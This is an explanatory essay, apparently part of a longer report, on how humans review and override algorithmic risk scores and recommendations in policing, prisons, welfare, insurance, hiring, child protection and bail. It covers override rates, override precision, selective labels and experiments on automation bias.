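Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will again attack a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software assigns one of five risk levels, from no apparent risk to extreme. The level determines which protective measures the police must take. The police made more than 5.4 million assessments between the system's start in 2007 and July 2022, according to *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), a report on three Spanish prediction tools.

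At the end of each assessment, the officer records whether they agree with the risk level the software assigned. An officer who disagrees chooses another level and gives reasons. According to *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a book on the system, officers agree about 95% of the time, which implies that they override about 5% of the levels.

The 5% figure comes from a 2014 study, as AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also notes, and the police have changed the questionnaires several times since then. In January 2025 the government announced a major overhaul after officials faced questions about how well the system worked, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The figure may therefore not describe what officers do now.

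*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), which Eticas conducted without access to the system's data, treats the 95% agreement rate as a sign that officers delegate the decision to the software. That may be right, but the rate alone does not prove it. Martínez Garay explains that officers can raise the risk level but cannot lower it, so they can correct only scores that are too low.

The questionnaire may not score many cases too low. Martínez Garay describes a study of 7,147 complaints in which the police recorded new violence in 14.3% of cases within about ten months. The questionnaire had placed about 21% of the cases with new violence at the two lowest levels, or roughly 3% of all complaints. An override rate of 5% is therefore high enough to correct every score of this kind, but it doesn't show that officers raised the right ones.

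Scores that were too high may have been far more common. Of the women the questionnaire rated medium risk or above, about 83% had no new violence on record in that period. But some of them may have been safe because the police protected them. In the same study, the police recorded new violence in 38.7% of 194 cases rated as risky that had lost police protection, compared with 13.6% of protected cases. So a prediction that does not come true is not always an error, which makes the ceiling harder to calculate for risk scores than for benefit claims.

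The override rate also counts small and large changes the same way. In 2019 an officer raised a woman's score by one level, from no apparent risk to low, and her partner or former partner later killed her.

Officers also influence the score before they see it. Two police officers told Martínez Garay's team that almost every item on the questionnaire requires a judgement, such as whether a man's jealousy is exaggerated. An officer who accepts the result is therefore partly agreeing with her own answers. If she thinks a woman is in danger, she could also answer the doubtful items in a way that raises the score, and then she wouldn't need to override it. By contrast, the caseworker at the benefits agency has no part in producing the score she sees.

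### Prisoners in Catalonia and unemployed people in Poland

Prison staff in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate, among other things, whether a prisoner will reoffend. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* describes how staff interview each prisoner every six months and enter their findings into the software, which rates the risk as low, medium or high. About 750 people work with the tool every day. Around 100 of them are "validators", who decide whether the rating fits the information their colleagues entered.

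Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' decision matches the RisCanvi rating "in 95% of cases, if not more", which would put the override rate at 5% or less. The often-quoted figure of about 3% is consistent with this, but Camps was giving an estimate and did not say how many decisions it covered.

His estimate concerns the risk rating, not release. Camps said that a prisoner with a high rating may still be released and one with a low rating may have to stay. Staff could therefore accept every rating and still make their own decisions about parole. By contrast, if the agency's caseworker accepts a recommendation to refuse, the applicant gets no money.

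The tool's accuracy alone can't explain such high agreement. AlgorithmWatch cites an analysis of official data from 2014 in which more than four in five of the tool's predictions that a prisoner would reoffend were wrong, though staff have updated the tool since then. Validators also couldn't have known in advance which predictions would be wrong. Castillo Ocaranza, a researcher who has studied RisCanvi, considers it about as accurate as human experts and finds that it tends to be more lenient than prison officials. If the validators would have been harsher without the tool, some of their agreement must come from following it.

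Knowing which ratings the validators change would help show whether they really review them. A later audit by the Spanish firm Dribia found no serious discrimination by age, gender or nationality, but it found that the tool had failed to detect that prisoners under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend (Euronews, 2024). If validators had raised the ratings of many such prisoners, that would suggest real review even if they changed only 3% of ratings overall.

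*What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* examines software that Poland's job centres used to sort every unemployed person into one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could apply for. *Profiling the unemployed*, by Niklas, reports that 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. Counsellors could reportedly change a profile but did so in fewer than 1% of cases. This override rate needs confirmation and is a weaker basis for comparison than the Spanish one.

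If it is right, the way counsellors collected the information may be part of the reason. They asked open questions but had to fit the replies into fixed answers. Niklas cites a question about the main obstacle to returning to work, which had 22 possible answers. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the ministry also advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire from the people they interviewed, to prevent abuse. People who could not see which answer the counsellor had chosen could hardly point out a mistake.

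### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

In many US states, a doctor must review a claim before a health insurer can reject it on medical grounds. The news outlets ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained internal Cigna records showing that the insurer's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna's system uses a fixed rule rather than a score. It compares each claim with a list of the tests and procedures the company accepts for each diagnosis. If a claim doesn't match, the software marks it for denial, and a doctor signs the denials electronically in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

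The records count denials, so they don't show how often doctors overrode the rule. The review time is stronger evidence than an override rate would be. Nobody can open and read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors did not check the rule's decisions, even if all of them were correct. At 1.2 seconds each, the agency's caseworker would finish all 10,000 applications in three hours and 20 minutes.

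Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews take place after treatment, so they do not stop anyone from receiving care. Former Cigna doctors confirmed to ProPublica that they had used the system to reject claims quickly.

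Disagreeing with the software would have cost Cigna money. Former executives said an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Many of the claims were worth no more than that, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay them until bulk denial made it worthwhile to refuse them. When Cigna considered adding a test of the nervous system to the list in 2014, it expected to deny more than 17,800 additional claims a year and save about $2.4 million. Alan Muney, the former executive who developed the system, said reviewing each denial by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors.

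Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal against these denials. At that rate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 would have stood without anyone looking at them again. Nicholas van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

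Appeals are also a poor guide to how many unappealed denials were wrong. ProPublica reported that in a separate Cigna business, which covers people on the public Medicare programme, patients appealed about one in five refusals to approve a procedure in advance, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of wrong refusals among those not appealed could be much lower.

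### UK employers and the missing denominator

Some organisations may have no overrides to count because nobody reviews the scores. In March 2026 the ICO reported on its work with more than 30 employers that used automated tools in recruitment. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ICO Publishes Guidance Regarding Regulatory Expectations On The Use Of Automated Decision-making* (2026), the ICO found that employers often relied solely on the tools, without effective human oversight. It also found that employers did not consistently let candidates challenge decisions, and that many had assessed the risks to candidates' data poorly or not at all.

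The ICO's findings do not include an override rate, and 30 or so employers may not represent the rest. But the findings are a reason to ask which decisions an employer counts when it calculates its override rate. Suppose software rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants without anyone reviewing them, and a recruiter reads the 100 it recommends. If she turns down 20 of those, her override rate is 20%, which looks like independent judgement, but across all 1,000 applicants it is 2%.

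### Child-welfare workers and bail judges

People who work with scores in other settings often make decisions that differ from them. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies a large county in the western United States where teams decide which reports of child abuse or neglect need a follow-up. Each team has a supervisor and up to three caseworkers, and discusses up to four reports in an hour. From December 2021, the supervisor could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years.

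For technical reasons, the software could show the score only in morning meetings, so the researchers compared morning and afternoon decisions. Their data covered about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, each for one child named in one report. In the 12,243 observations used to compare meetings after the launch, teams consulted the score 4,424 times. If nobody consulted it in the afternoon, teams used it in about three-quarters of the morning cases.

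The score's overall effect on whether teams ordered a follow-up was mostly too small to distinguish from chance, and the effects the researchers did find faded over time. They conclude that teams with the score ordered fewer follow-ups in low-risk cases, but a simple comparison of averages in the same paper suggests these teams ordered more. The researchers also lacked records of which earlier reports had gone to morning meetings, so they could not fully check whether morning and afternoon teams had behaved alike before the launch.

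The county told teams to treat the score as one more piece of information, so this is not strictly an override rate. Teams also had a good reason to depart from the score, because the model was designed to use the family's history but not the new allegation, which the team could read. For example, a family with no history could get a low score even when a teacher had just reported a serious injury.

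In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed word-for-word transcripts of similar discussions in Douglas County. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to the past or to particular risk factors and left out the context. They seldom changed a decision to match the score, but they did not object to algorithms on principle.

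Unlike a log of overrides, transcripts can therefore show the reason for each disagreement. They do not prove that the caseworkers were right, since people can find a reason to dismiss almost any score. But a team that argues about the allegation for 15 minutes is reviewing the case, whatever it decides.

US judges have also departed from risk scores when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Since 2011, Kentucky has required judges to consider these scores and has made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that judges changed their practice at first, then gradually returned to their old habits. The economist Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the default for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

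An overall override rate can hide differences between groups. If the agency's caseworker overrode 8% of refusals for applicants born in the country and 2% for an equally large group born abroad, the agency would report a rate of 5%. Overriding more often would not help the second group if she still gave the benefit of the doubt mainly to the first.

### Why reviewers approve

Child-welfare teams had about 15 minutes per report, and Cigna's doctors took about a second per claim. The jobs differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of time. Still, reviewers who have no time to open a file cannot find a reason in it to disagree. Eticas cites a suggestion that Spanish officers become less willing to question the score as their workload grows. Repetition may also matter, as it did for the testers of Anthropic's coding agent, who rejected fewer dangerous commands later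 in a session.

Managers can add to the pressure by measuring speed. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these claims. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. A doctor who read the files would have looked slow on the scorecard, even if she had found hundreds of mistakes.

The extra time an override takes can be enough to limit the override rate. Suppose the agency turns its original filter back on and gives the caseworker 200 hours for the 9,900 recommendations that pass it. Reading each for one minute takes 165 hours. If every override takes another 15 minutes, because she has to phone the applicant and write down her reasons, the remaining 35 hours are enough for 140 overrides. However alert she is, her override rate cannot exceed about 1.4%, and she can correct at most 16% of the 900 errors. Correcting all 900 would take 225 hours on top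 of the reading time.

Accepting the score is also easier than rejecting it, because a Spanish officer who accepts it only has to confirm it, while one who rejects it must explain why. This probably discourages some careless overrides along with some good ones. The ministry can use the explanations to improve the system. If officers also had to give a reason for accepting a score, accepting would no longer be easier, but they would run out of time sooner.

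Requiring a supervisor's sign-off can lower the recorded override rate. If the caseworker proposes 140 overrides and her supervisor accepts 70, the log may show a rate of 0.7%, although she disagreed with the system twice as often. She may also stop proposing overrides she expects the supervisor to reject. Sign-off could still be worthwhile if most of the rejected proposals were mistakes. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, the supervisor took part in the discussion, so caseworkers did not need to win approval afterwards. None of these field studies measures how much sign-off alone changes the rate.

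Fear of blame can raise or lower the override rate. A caseworker is safer following a recommendation to refuse an applicant than overriding it. If she overrides it and pays someone who turns out not to qualify, the mistake is hers alone, whereas she can point to the score to defend a wrongful refusal, and that error may never be discovered.

In child protection, doing nothing can be dangerous. Haim and Vaithianathan note that an agency that fails to prevent serious harm to a child is likely to face bad publicity and political pressure, so one could expect it to investigate too often. A worker who feared this would readily override low scores but hardly ever override high ones. Spanish police have a similar reason to raise a woman's risk level, but each increase also commits them to more work, and at the extreme level they must guard her permanently.

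The agency would learn more by counting overrides in each direction separately. If the caseworker changed 100 of the 9,900 recommendations, her override rate would be about 1% whether she turned refusals into payments or payments into refusals.

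## Whether overrides correct errors in real decisions

Even with separate counts for each direction, the agency would not know how often the caseworker is right when she disagrees with the system. This is her override precision, the share of her overrides that replace a wrong recommendation with a right decision. Suppose she reviews all 10,000 recommendations, with the filter off again, and overrides 500. If her precision is 60%, she removes 300 errors but turns 200 right recommendations into wrong decisions. Her net correction, errors removed minus errors introduced, is 100, so the agency makes 900 wrong decisions instead of 1,000.

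Overriding 500 at random would give a precision of about 10% and leave 1,400 wrong decisions. When a case has only two possible outcomes, such as paying or refusing, the rule is:

*net correction = number of overrides × (2 × override precision − 1)*

| Precision of 500 overrides | Errors removed | Errors added | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (random) | 50 | 450 | 1,400 |
| 30% | 150 | 350 | 1,200 |
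| 50% | 250 | 250 | 1,000 |
| 60% | 300 | 200 | 900 |
| 90% | 450 | 50 | 600 |

The break-even point is 50% only if both kinds of error are equally bad. Suppose the agency thinks a wrongful refusal does three times as much harm as a wrongful payment. Changing refusals to payments then reduces harm if more than 25% of those overrides are right, while changing payments to refusals does so only if more than 75% are right. A caseworker's overrides could therefore increase the number of errors and still reduce the total harm.

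### Outcomes that nobody sees

An expert can recheck a benefits file to see whether the applicant qualified. Bail decisions are much harder to check because they rest on predictions. In many US courts, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant may go free until trial, and may require a deposit known as cash bail. A risk score predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offence. If the judge releases someone with a high score, the court eventually finds out what that person does, but if she detains someone with a low score, nobody learns what they would have done if released.

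*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes the selective labels problem, in which records show whether released people went on to offend but not whether detained people would have. This makes harsh judges look better than they are. A judge who detained everybody would appear to make no errors, because she would never release anyone who went on to offend and the records would not show which detentions were unnecessary.

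Comparing the people whom judges treated differently does not solve the problem. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a randomised trial of 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Judges there decided from paper files, without a hearing, and were harsher than the tool. When the tool recommended release without bail, judges still required cash bail about 80% of the time if they had not seen the recommendation and about 72% of the time if they had.

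Among defendants whom the tool would have released and whose judges had not seen its recommendation, police rearrested 14.0% of those who got cash bail and 9.8% of those whom the judge released. Bail itself can affect rearrest, so this difference does not show that the judges had identified riskier people. Someone who cannot pay stays in jail and cannot offend outside it, while someone who loses a job in jail may be more likely to offend later. Jail may also be why some of the other 86% who got cash bail were not rearrested, so we cannot assume that the judges should have released them all.

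Imai and colleagues sort defendants into four groups by how cash bail would affect them: those who would offend with or without it, those who would not offend in either case, those it would keep from offending, and those it would push into offending. An ordinary risk score predicts only what happens after release. Two people with the same high score may therefore respond to bail in opposite ways, and a judge may be right to override the score for only one of them.

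### Bail judges and an algorithm at equal release rates

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed a method to estimate the missing outcomes. They studied 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

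Lenient judges release more people, including riskier ones, so comparing misconduct rates directly would be unfair to them. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who overrides the algorithm only to release more people, but ranks defendants in the same order, would match it on this test, and she could do better than it only by making better choices about which defendants to release.

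The algorithm's 80% includes some people whom the judge detained, so their outcomes are missing. The researchers filled the gap in three steps:

1. The court's rota assigned judges to cases almost at random among defendants arrested at the same time and place, so the judges saw similar mixes of people.
2. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The misconduct rate among those defendants is therefore close to the rate for everyone with such scores.
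3. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers plotted the judges' misconduct rates against their release rates and extended the line to a release rate of 100%.

An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Without the random assignment, the data would have been consistent with any share from 0% to 98%. At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) than the algorithm's would have. The result hardly changed when the researchers counted only violent offences or weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society.

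Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. That figure is much less certain, since the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all. About 15.9% of released defendants went on to commit misconduct, but the researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone. On those figures, jailed defendants were less risky on average than released ones, although the difference is within the margin of error.

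#### What marks the better judges

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the worse judges did, and for similar-looking defendants, so a court could not have identified them from override rates alone. Experience, gender, political party and a law degree did not predict performance, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

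The difference seems to come from how judges used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the worse ones gave more weight to race and other demographic factors. The worse judges also overreacted to memorable cases. After hearing about another defendant arrested for serious violence while on pretrial release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable drop in misconduct.

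Skill explains more of this than luck. Judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise. However, the researchers could not grade individual judges reliably. Their "better" group is generous because it includes every judge except those the data showed, with at least 90% probability, to be worse than the algorithm.

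These judges also had little chance to learn anything the algorithm didn't already have. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. They rarely asked the defendant anything, and the prosecutor was almost never there. The study is strong evidence against overrides by people who read roughly the same information the algorithm has processed, but weaker evidence about people who can gather more, such as a caseworker who can phone the applicant.

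The study also measures judges only by the aim local law gave them, which was to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low. A judge who released a single parent for the sake of the children might look unskilled because she was pursuing a different aim. The law did not permit such aims, and the results were similar across groups of defendants, but the data cannot show what every judge was trying to do.

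### Managers and doctors who depart from recommendations

Employers face the same gap in their records, since they never learn how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied managers who could overrule hiring tests. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary, managers who often overrode the tests made worse hires overall. If those managers had mostly been acting on valuable knowledge about the applicants, one would expect their hires to be at least as good as other managers'.

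The result supports a warning about managers who often overrule a test. It does not show what share of their overrides were correct, because some of the exceptions may have been excellent hires. Angelova and colleagues noted in a 2022 draft of their paper that the hiring study could not quantify how much discretion changed the accuracy of decisions. In their own bail data, a judge's override rate did not predict performance, so the data do not support a general rule that frequent overriders do worse.

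Studies of doctors who depart from written guidelines are similarly mixed. Abaluck and others, cited by Angelova and colleagues, found that most departures from guidelines on atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, were not justified by measurable differences in how patients would respond to treatment. But Finkelstein and others found that doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they knew more. Doctors have strong reason to decide well about their own treatment, so some departures probably reflect better information.

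### The randomised trial in Dane County

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether judges decide better when they see a score from the Public Safety Assessment, the tool that the Utah counties also used. The tool uses a defendant's age and criminal history to rate the risk of a missed court date, a new offence and a new violent offence. A local formula then combines these ratings with other considerations to recommend either cash bail or release on a signature.

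Whether a judge's file included the score was essentially random, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early paper on the trial. It depended on the number a court employee gave each case as it arrived. With or without the score, every judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Defence lawyers sometimes told the judge how long the defendant had lived in the area and whether the defendant had a job or family there.

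Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. Judges' decisions differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases when they did not see it and about 24% when they did. Seeing the recommendation therefore changed some decisions, but the share of wrong decisions stayed the same.

They could compare error rates without knowing what the people with cash bail would have done. In each group, let *U* be the unknown number of defendants who would offend if released. A judge can make two kinds of error:

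- She releases someone who offends. The court can count these cases.
- She requires cash bail from someone who would not have offended. This number equals everyone with cash bail minus those among them who would have offended. The latter are *U* minus the released defendants who did offend.

Adding the two gives:

*errors = 2 × released defendants who offended + defendants with cash bail − U*

Because defendants were assigned to the two groups at random, *U* should be about the same in both and cancels when one group's error total is subtracted from the other's. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, judges require cash bail from 250 people, and 100 of those they release offend. With the score, they require it from 240, and 105 of those they release offend. Both groups then have 450 − *U* errors, so the score has not changed the number of errors, even though nobody knows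 what that number is.

The trial had no group in which the score decided alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how it would have done. Even so, the score would have made significantly more errors than the judges on missed court dates and new violent offences, whether or not the judges saw it. It tended to recommend cash bail for more people who would not have offended. A large language model deciding alone also did worse than the judges. Judges who saw the score's recommendation made fewer errors than it would have made alone, so their overrides corrected more errors than they introduced on those two measures.

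The two studies make different comparisons, which may explain why their results appear to conflict. The Dane County formula recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges required it in about 25%. Some of the formula's extra errors may therefore come from the threshold officials chose, and a more lenient one might have done better with the same scores. Angelova and colleagues remove this effect by holding the release rate constant, so they test only how well judges and the algorithm rank defendants. A benefits agency should care about both the threshold and the ranking. An override that corrects a badly chosen threshold still helps the applicant, though the manager could fix the problem for everyone by moving the threshold.

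Judges in Utah were far harsher than the tool's recommendations, while those in Dane County were more lenient. The ratings work the same way in both places, but each area has its own formula for turning them into a recommendation. Because of these differences, evidence that overrides helped in Dane County doesn't show that they help in Utah.

The Dane County trial had fewer than 2,000 cases, so it could have missed a small improvement from showing judges the score. But its finding is consistent with *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, which concludes that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

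Recommendations can have larger effects in close cases. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in close cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences judges face for certain decisions. A judge or caseworker who fears blame may therefore follow a recommendation without believing it is right.

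### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

The Pennsylvania child-welfare office that Green exempts from his criticism of human review is in Allegheny County. Workers on its hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to "screen in" for investigation. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that the software calculates from county records. The first version predicted whether someone would report the child again or the authorities would remove the child from home. If the score for risk of removal was 18 or higher, the system labelled the case a mandatory screen-in, and only a supervisor could decide against investigating.

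A software fault then created a test that would have been unethical to run on purpose. The system often recorded a zero where a family's file contained something else. As a result, many scores were wrong, more often too low than too high. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, report that the fault lasted until February 2019 and that the workers did not know about it. But the workers could still look up the correct records, and they had heard what the caller said.

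De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that workers saw with corrected scores the county later calculated. Among cases displayed as 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but about 30% of the others. If they had simply followed the displayed score, they would have treated cases with the same score alike. They were also less likely to follow a mandatory label when it was wrong, screening in 66% of all cases with the label but 57% of those that should not have had it.

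The second comparison is less reassuring than the first, because workers still investigated more than half of the wrongly labelled cases. A later, fuller analysis by the same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova's *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, controlled for the type of allegation, the month and the individual worker. It found strong evidence that workers avoided overlooking children whose scores were too low, and weak evidence that wrong mandatory labels led to unnecessary investigations. Only 41 cases had such a label, which is too few to confirm the second finding.

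Workers may not have noticed that any score was wrong. The errors were not random, and the families whose scores were too low may have been riskier in ways that a worker could hear in the call. She might then have reached the right answer by judging the allegation on its merits, without suspecting the software. The result for the child is the same, but an agency's staff may correct bad scores and never report that the system is broken.

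The investigation results suggest that many of these overrides were right. When a family's score was understated, investigators were more likely to offer services or reopen an earlier case than they were for comparable families with correct scores. This evidence is also limited, because the investigators worked for the same county and nobody investigated the families whom the hotline screened out.

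Reviewers may also be better at correcting errors in one direction than in the other. Fogliato and colleagues describe a study by Bushway and others of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that people had miscalculated. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but gave more lenient sentences when a recommendation for a violent offence was too low. In Allegheny County, by contrast, workers were better at correcting scores that were too low. In either place, someone who tested only one kind of error would have misjudged how well people corrected the other kind.

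#### The gap between Black and white children

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened if the county had let the tool decide alone. They assumed it would screen in every child with a score of 15 or more.

| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
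| Workers before the tool (January 2015 to July 2016) | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical, August 2016 to May 2018) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |
| Workers with the tool (same period) | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |

Workers more than halved the racial gap in screening that the tool alone would have produced. They overrode the tool in both directions for both groups rather than simply adjusting decisions by race, but they screened out a larger share of the Black children it would have screened in. In interviews, many said the tool gave high scores to families with long records of contact with public services, which Black families are more likely to have. Some also tried to allow for callers who report Black families too readily.

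The 20-point figure depends on a policy that the county never adopted. Other thresholds mostly gave smaller gaps, but these were always larger than the workers' gap. Fogliato and colleagues used the displayed scores, counted calls instead of children, and assumed that relying on the tool alone would lead to as many investigations as the workers' decisions did. On that basis, the gap would have been 15 points for the tool alone, compared with 9 for the workers.

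The tool may not have caused the fall from 11.3 points to 9, because the county introduced it everywhere at once and other policies changed around the same time. A smaller gap is also not necessarily fairer. If children in one group face more danger, treating the groups more alike could leave some of those children without help. Cheng and Chouldechova found that other factors, including which families the software fault affected, could explain differences in how workers treated Black and white children with the same score.

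Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as correct if the authorities removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. By this measure, 51.0% of the tool's decisions would have been correct, compared with 46.5% of the workers', so the workers' overrides introduced more errors than they corrected.

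The workers disputed the measure. A second report may come from a former partner with a grudge, and the authorities are more likely to remove a child once they are investigating the family. Workers said they looked for immediate danger, such as a home with no food, rather than the chance of removal within two years. The measure also favours the tool because it uses outcomes like those the tool was trained to predict. The overrides narrowed the racial gap and made predictions worse, but the data cannot show whether they left children safer.

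### Why the results differ

Reviewers did best where they had important information that the system lacked. Workers on the Allegheny hotline heard the allegation, which the score did not properly reflect, and spent about half an hour on each call. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city had a short report that already contained the algorithm's main inputs. A caseworker who learns about the funeral loan is like the hotline workers, while one who sees only the score and the form is closer to the judges.

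Extra information does not guarantee good overrides and can even make decisions worse. In the bail study, the better and worse judges read the same kind of report, but the worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which was not especially predictive of misconduct.

The quality of the score also matters, because a better system leaves fewer errors for a reviewer to find. Suppose the agency's caseworker overrides 60% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones. If 1,000 of the 10,000 recommendations are wrong, she corrects 600 errors and introduces 450, so 57% of her overrides are correct and total errors fall from 1,000 to 850.

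The agency then buys a better system that makes only 200 errors. With the same skill and care, she now makes 120 good overrides and 490 bad ones. Her precision drops to about 20%, and errors rise from 200 to 570. Overriding that helped while the software was faulty could therefore do harm once the software improves. This may partly explain why hotline workers did well against miscalculated scores but were less accurate than the tool overall.

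Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers count as an error. The bail study measures missed court dates and new arrests, which judges had a legal duty to prevent. In Allegheny County, the workers had a different goal from the one the tool was built for. A benefits agency would have the same problem if it judged caseworkers by how many payments it later had to recover. That measure would miss wrongful refusals, so a caseworker could improve her results by refusing more people.

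Finally, an average can hide large differences in skill. Suppose two caseworkers each override 250 recommendations, one with 80% precision and the other with 20%. Together they make 250 good overrides and 250 bad ones, so their combined net correction is zero. The agency might decide that human review is pointless, although one caseworker has removed 150 errors on balance and the other has added 150.

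## What experiments show about deference to algorithmic advice

The agency could compare its two caseworkers properly only if both reviewed the same files and somebody knew the right answer to each. In a laboratory, researchers can choose cases with known outcomes, show the same case to some people with a recommendation and to others without one, and deliberately include wrong recommendations to see who follows them.

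### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system did not point it out, as when a pilot overlooks a wrong altitude setting because no alarm sounds. They make a commission error when they follow the system's advice despite information that contradicts it, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning, without checking the other instruments. The distinction comes from research on automated cockpits in the 1990s, notably by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka.

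The agency's caseworker can make both mistakes. If she assumes that a file is sound because the filter did not flag it, she may miss an error. If she signs a refusal even though a letter in the file explains the large deposit, she has followed bad advice. A good filter may make the first mistake more likely, because it gives her a reason to relax about the files it does not flag.

It can be sensible to follow advice that turns out to be wrong. Suppose the caseworker would make 1,500 errors in 10,000 cases if she decided alone, while the system makes 1,000. If she cannot tell which recommendations are wrong, she does best by following them all. She still makes fewer errors than she would have made alone, but she is worthless as oversight because she repeats all 1,000 of the system's errors. An experiment therefore cannot show that people trust a system too much unless it records how they respond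 to good advice as well as wrong advice.

In an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023, as the EDPS describes it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience. These radiologists would not have been a reliable check on the system's errors, but the drop in accuracy alone does not prove that they would have done better overall by trusting the system less.

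### Lay people predicting risk

Ben Green, who surveyed the policies on human oversight, has also run experiments with the computer scientist Yiling Chen on how people use risk scores. For the first, reported in *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), they recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. Some participants also saw a risk score. All the defendants had been released, so the researchers knew what had happened.

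The second experiment, which Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, ran in March 2019, had 1,156 participants predicting the behaviour of defendants and 732 predicting whether borrowers would repay a loan. Both experiments used the same formula to mark each prediction:

*accuracy = 1 − (predicted probability − outcome)²*

The outcome is 1 if the defendant or borrower broke the terms and 0 if not. A prediction of 50% risk always scores 0.75, while a prediction of 0% or 100% scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

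| Task | People without the score | People with the score | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants, first experiment | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| Defendants, second experiment | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.803 |
| Borrowers, second experiment | 0.757 | 0.802 | 0.823 |

People were more accurate with the score each time, but still less accurate than the score alone. In the first experiment, 64% of those who saw the score performed worse than it over their 25 cases, and 24% performed better. Among defendants who did not break the terms, people without the score wrongly rated 17.7% as more likely than not to do so, compared with 14.8% for people with the score and 10.1% for the score alone.

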